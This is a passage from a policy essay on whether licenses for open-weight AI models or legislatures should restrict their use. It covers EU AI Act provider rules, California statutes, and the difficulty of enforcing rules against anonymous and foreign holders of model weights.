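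The Commission's position is more permissive than the Open Source Initiative's, but the exemption only spares A some paperwork that including the ban might otherwise require. It does not help A enforce the ban, and it is unavailable for the most capable models, where a safety restriction would matter most.

A license can also affect who counts as the provider. Suppose a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market in its terms. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4's multimodal models to European companies probably would not have this effect, because Meta lets companies based elsewhere sell products containing them in Europe.

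### Should legislatures or developers write the rules?

Henderson and Lemley want statutes, "not private fiat", to distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. They object that private terms give developers something like copyright in things they do not own, and they warn policymakers not to rely on terms that no court has tested. Companies have encouraged policymakers to rely on such terms. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could make high-stakes AI systems less fair, and Meta responded by citing the prohibited uses listed in its Llama 2 policy.

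The best evidence for Henderson and Lemley's view concerns sexual images made without the subject's consent. They knew of no developer that had sued over such images, but in August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make them. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, so it did not have to show that anyone had accepted a license. Henderson and Lemley concede that giving up on private terms would leave developers with even fewer ways to prevent misuse, though developers were hardly using the ones they had.

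Developers can change licenses faster than legislatures can change laws. California passed SB 942 in 2024, postponed it, and rewrote its licensing rules within weeks of their taking effect, and the rule for hosts has not yet started. A could add a restriction to its next release the day it learned of a danger. Laws can also fail in court. The Assembly committee reports that legal proceedings have blocked two 2024 California laws on election deepfakes. A private developer can usually restrict what people say with its model without facing the constitutional limits on government.

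A license can also apply across borders. If B is in a country with no AI laws, A's contract may be the only rule B has accepted, though A would still need a court willing to enforce it. A developer can also use a license to prohibit harms that no legislature has addressed. Cooley notes that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models do not apply to open weights.

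These are good reasons for A to include restrictions while it waits for legislation, especially if most of its users are companies that will read them. But they don't justify a legislature relying on A's license to address serious dangers, because the license cannot bind D and A can drop the restriction whenever it becomes commercially inconvenient.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised the intermediate possibility that an agency could review and approve a model's license before the developer releases the weights. The agency could then insist on clear, proportionate terms and reject bans on competition. But approval alone would not bind anyone who had not accepted the terms, so the legislature would also have to make them enforceable against later holders of the weights.

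### Anonymous and foreign holders

A statute can take away D's legal defenses, but somebody still has to find D, because a regulator can't fine someone known only by a username. SB 1000 accounts for this problem but doesn't solve it, since it requires A to act only against an "identifiable" licensee.

Regulators can more easily enforce a law against a foreign company if it wants local customers. The AI Act covers a developer in China or the United States that offers its model in the EU, and a fine or recall could threaten its business there. This matters because, as Cooley notes, many of the leading open-weight models come from outside the United States, including China. But the open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint a European representative, so a small foreign developer may have no one in Europe for regulators to contact, even though Europeans can download its model.

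A person abroad who downloads A's model and uses it only there is largely beyond both laws. Regulating hosting sites helps somewhat, but a site outside California's practical reach can ignore the 2027 rule, and no hosting rule applies to someone who copies the file from a friend.
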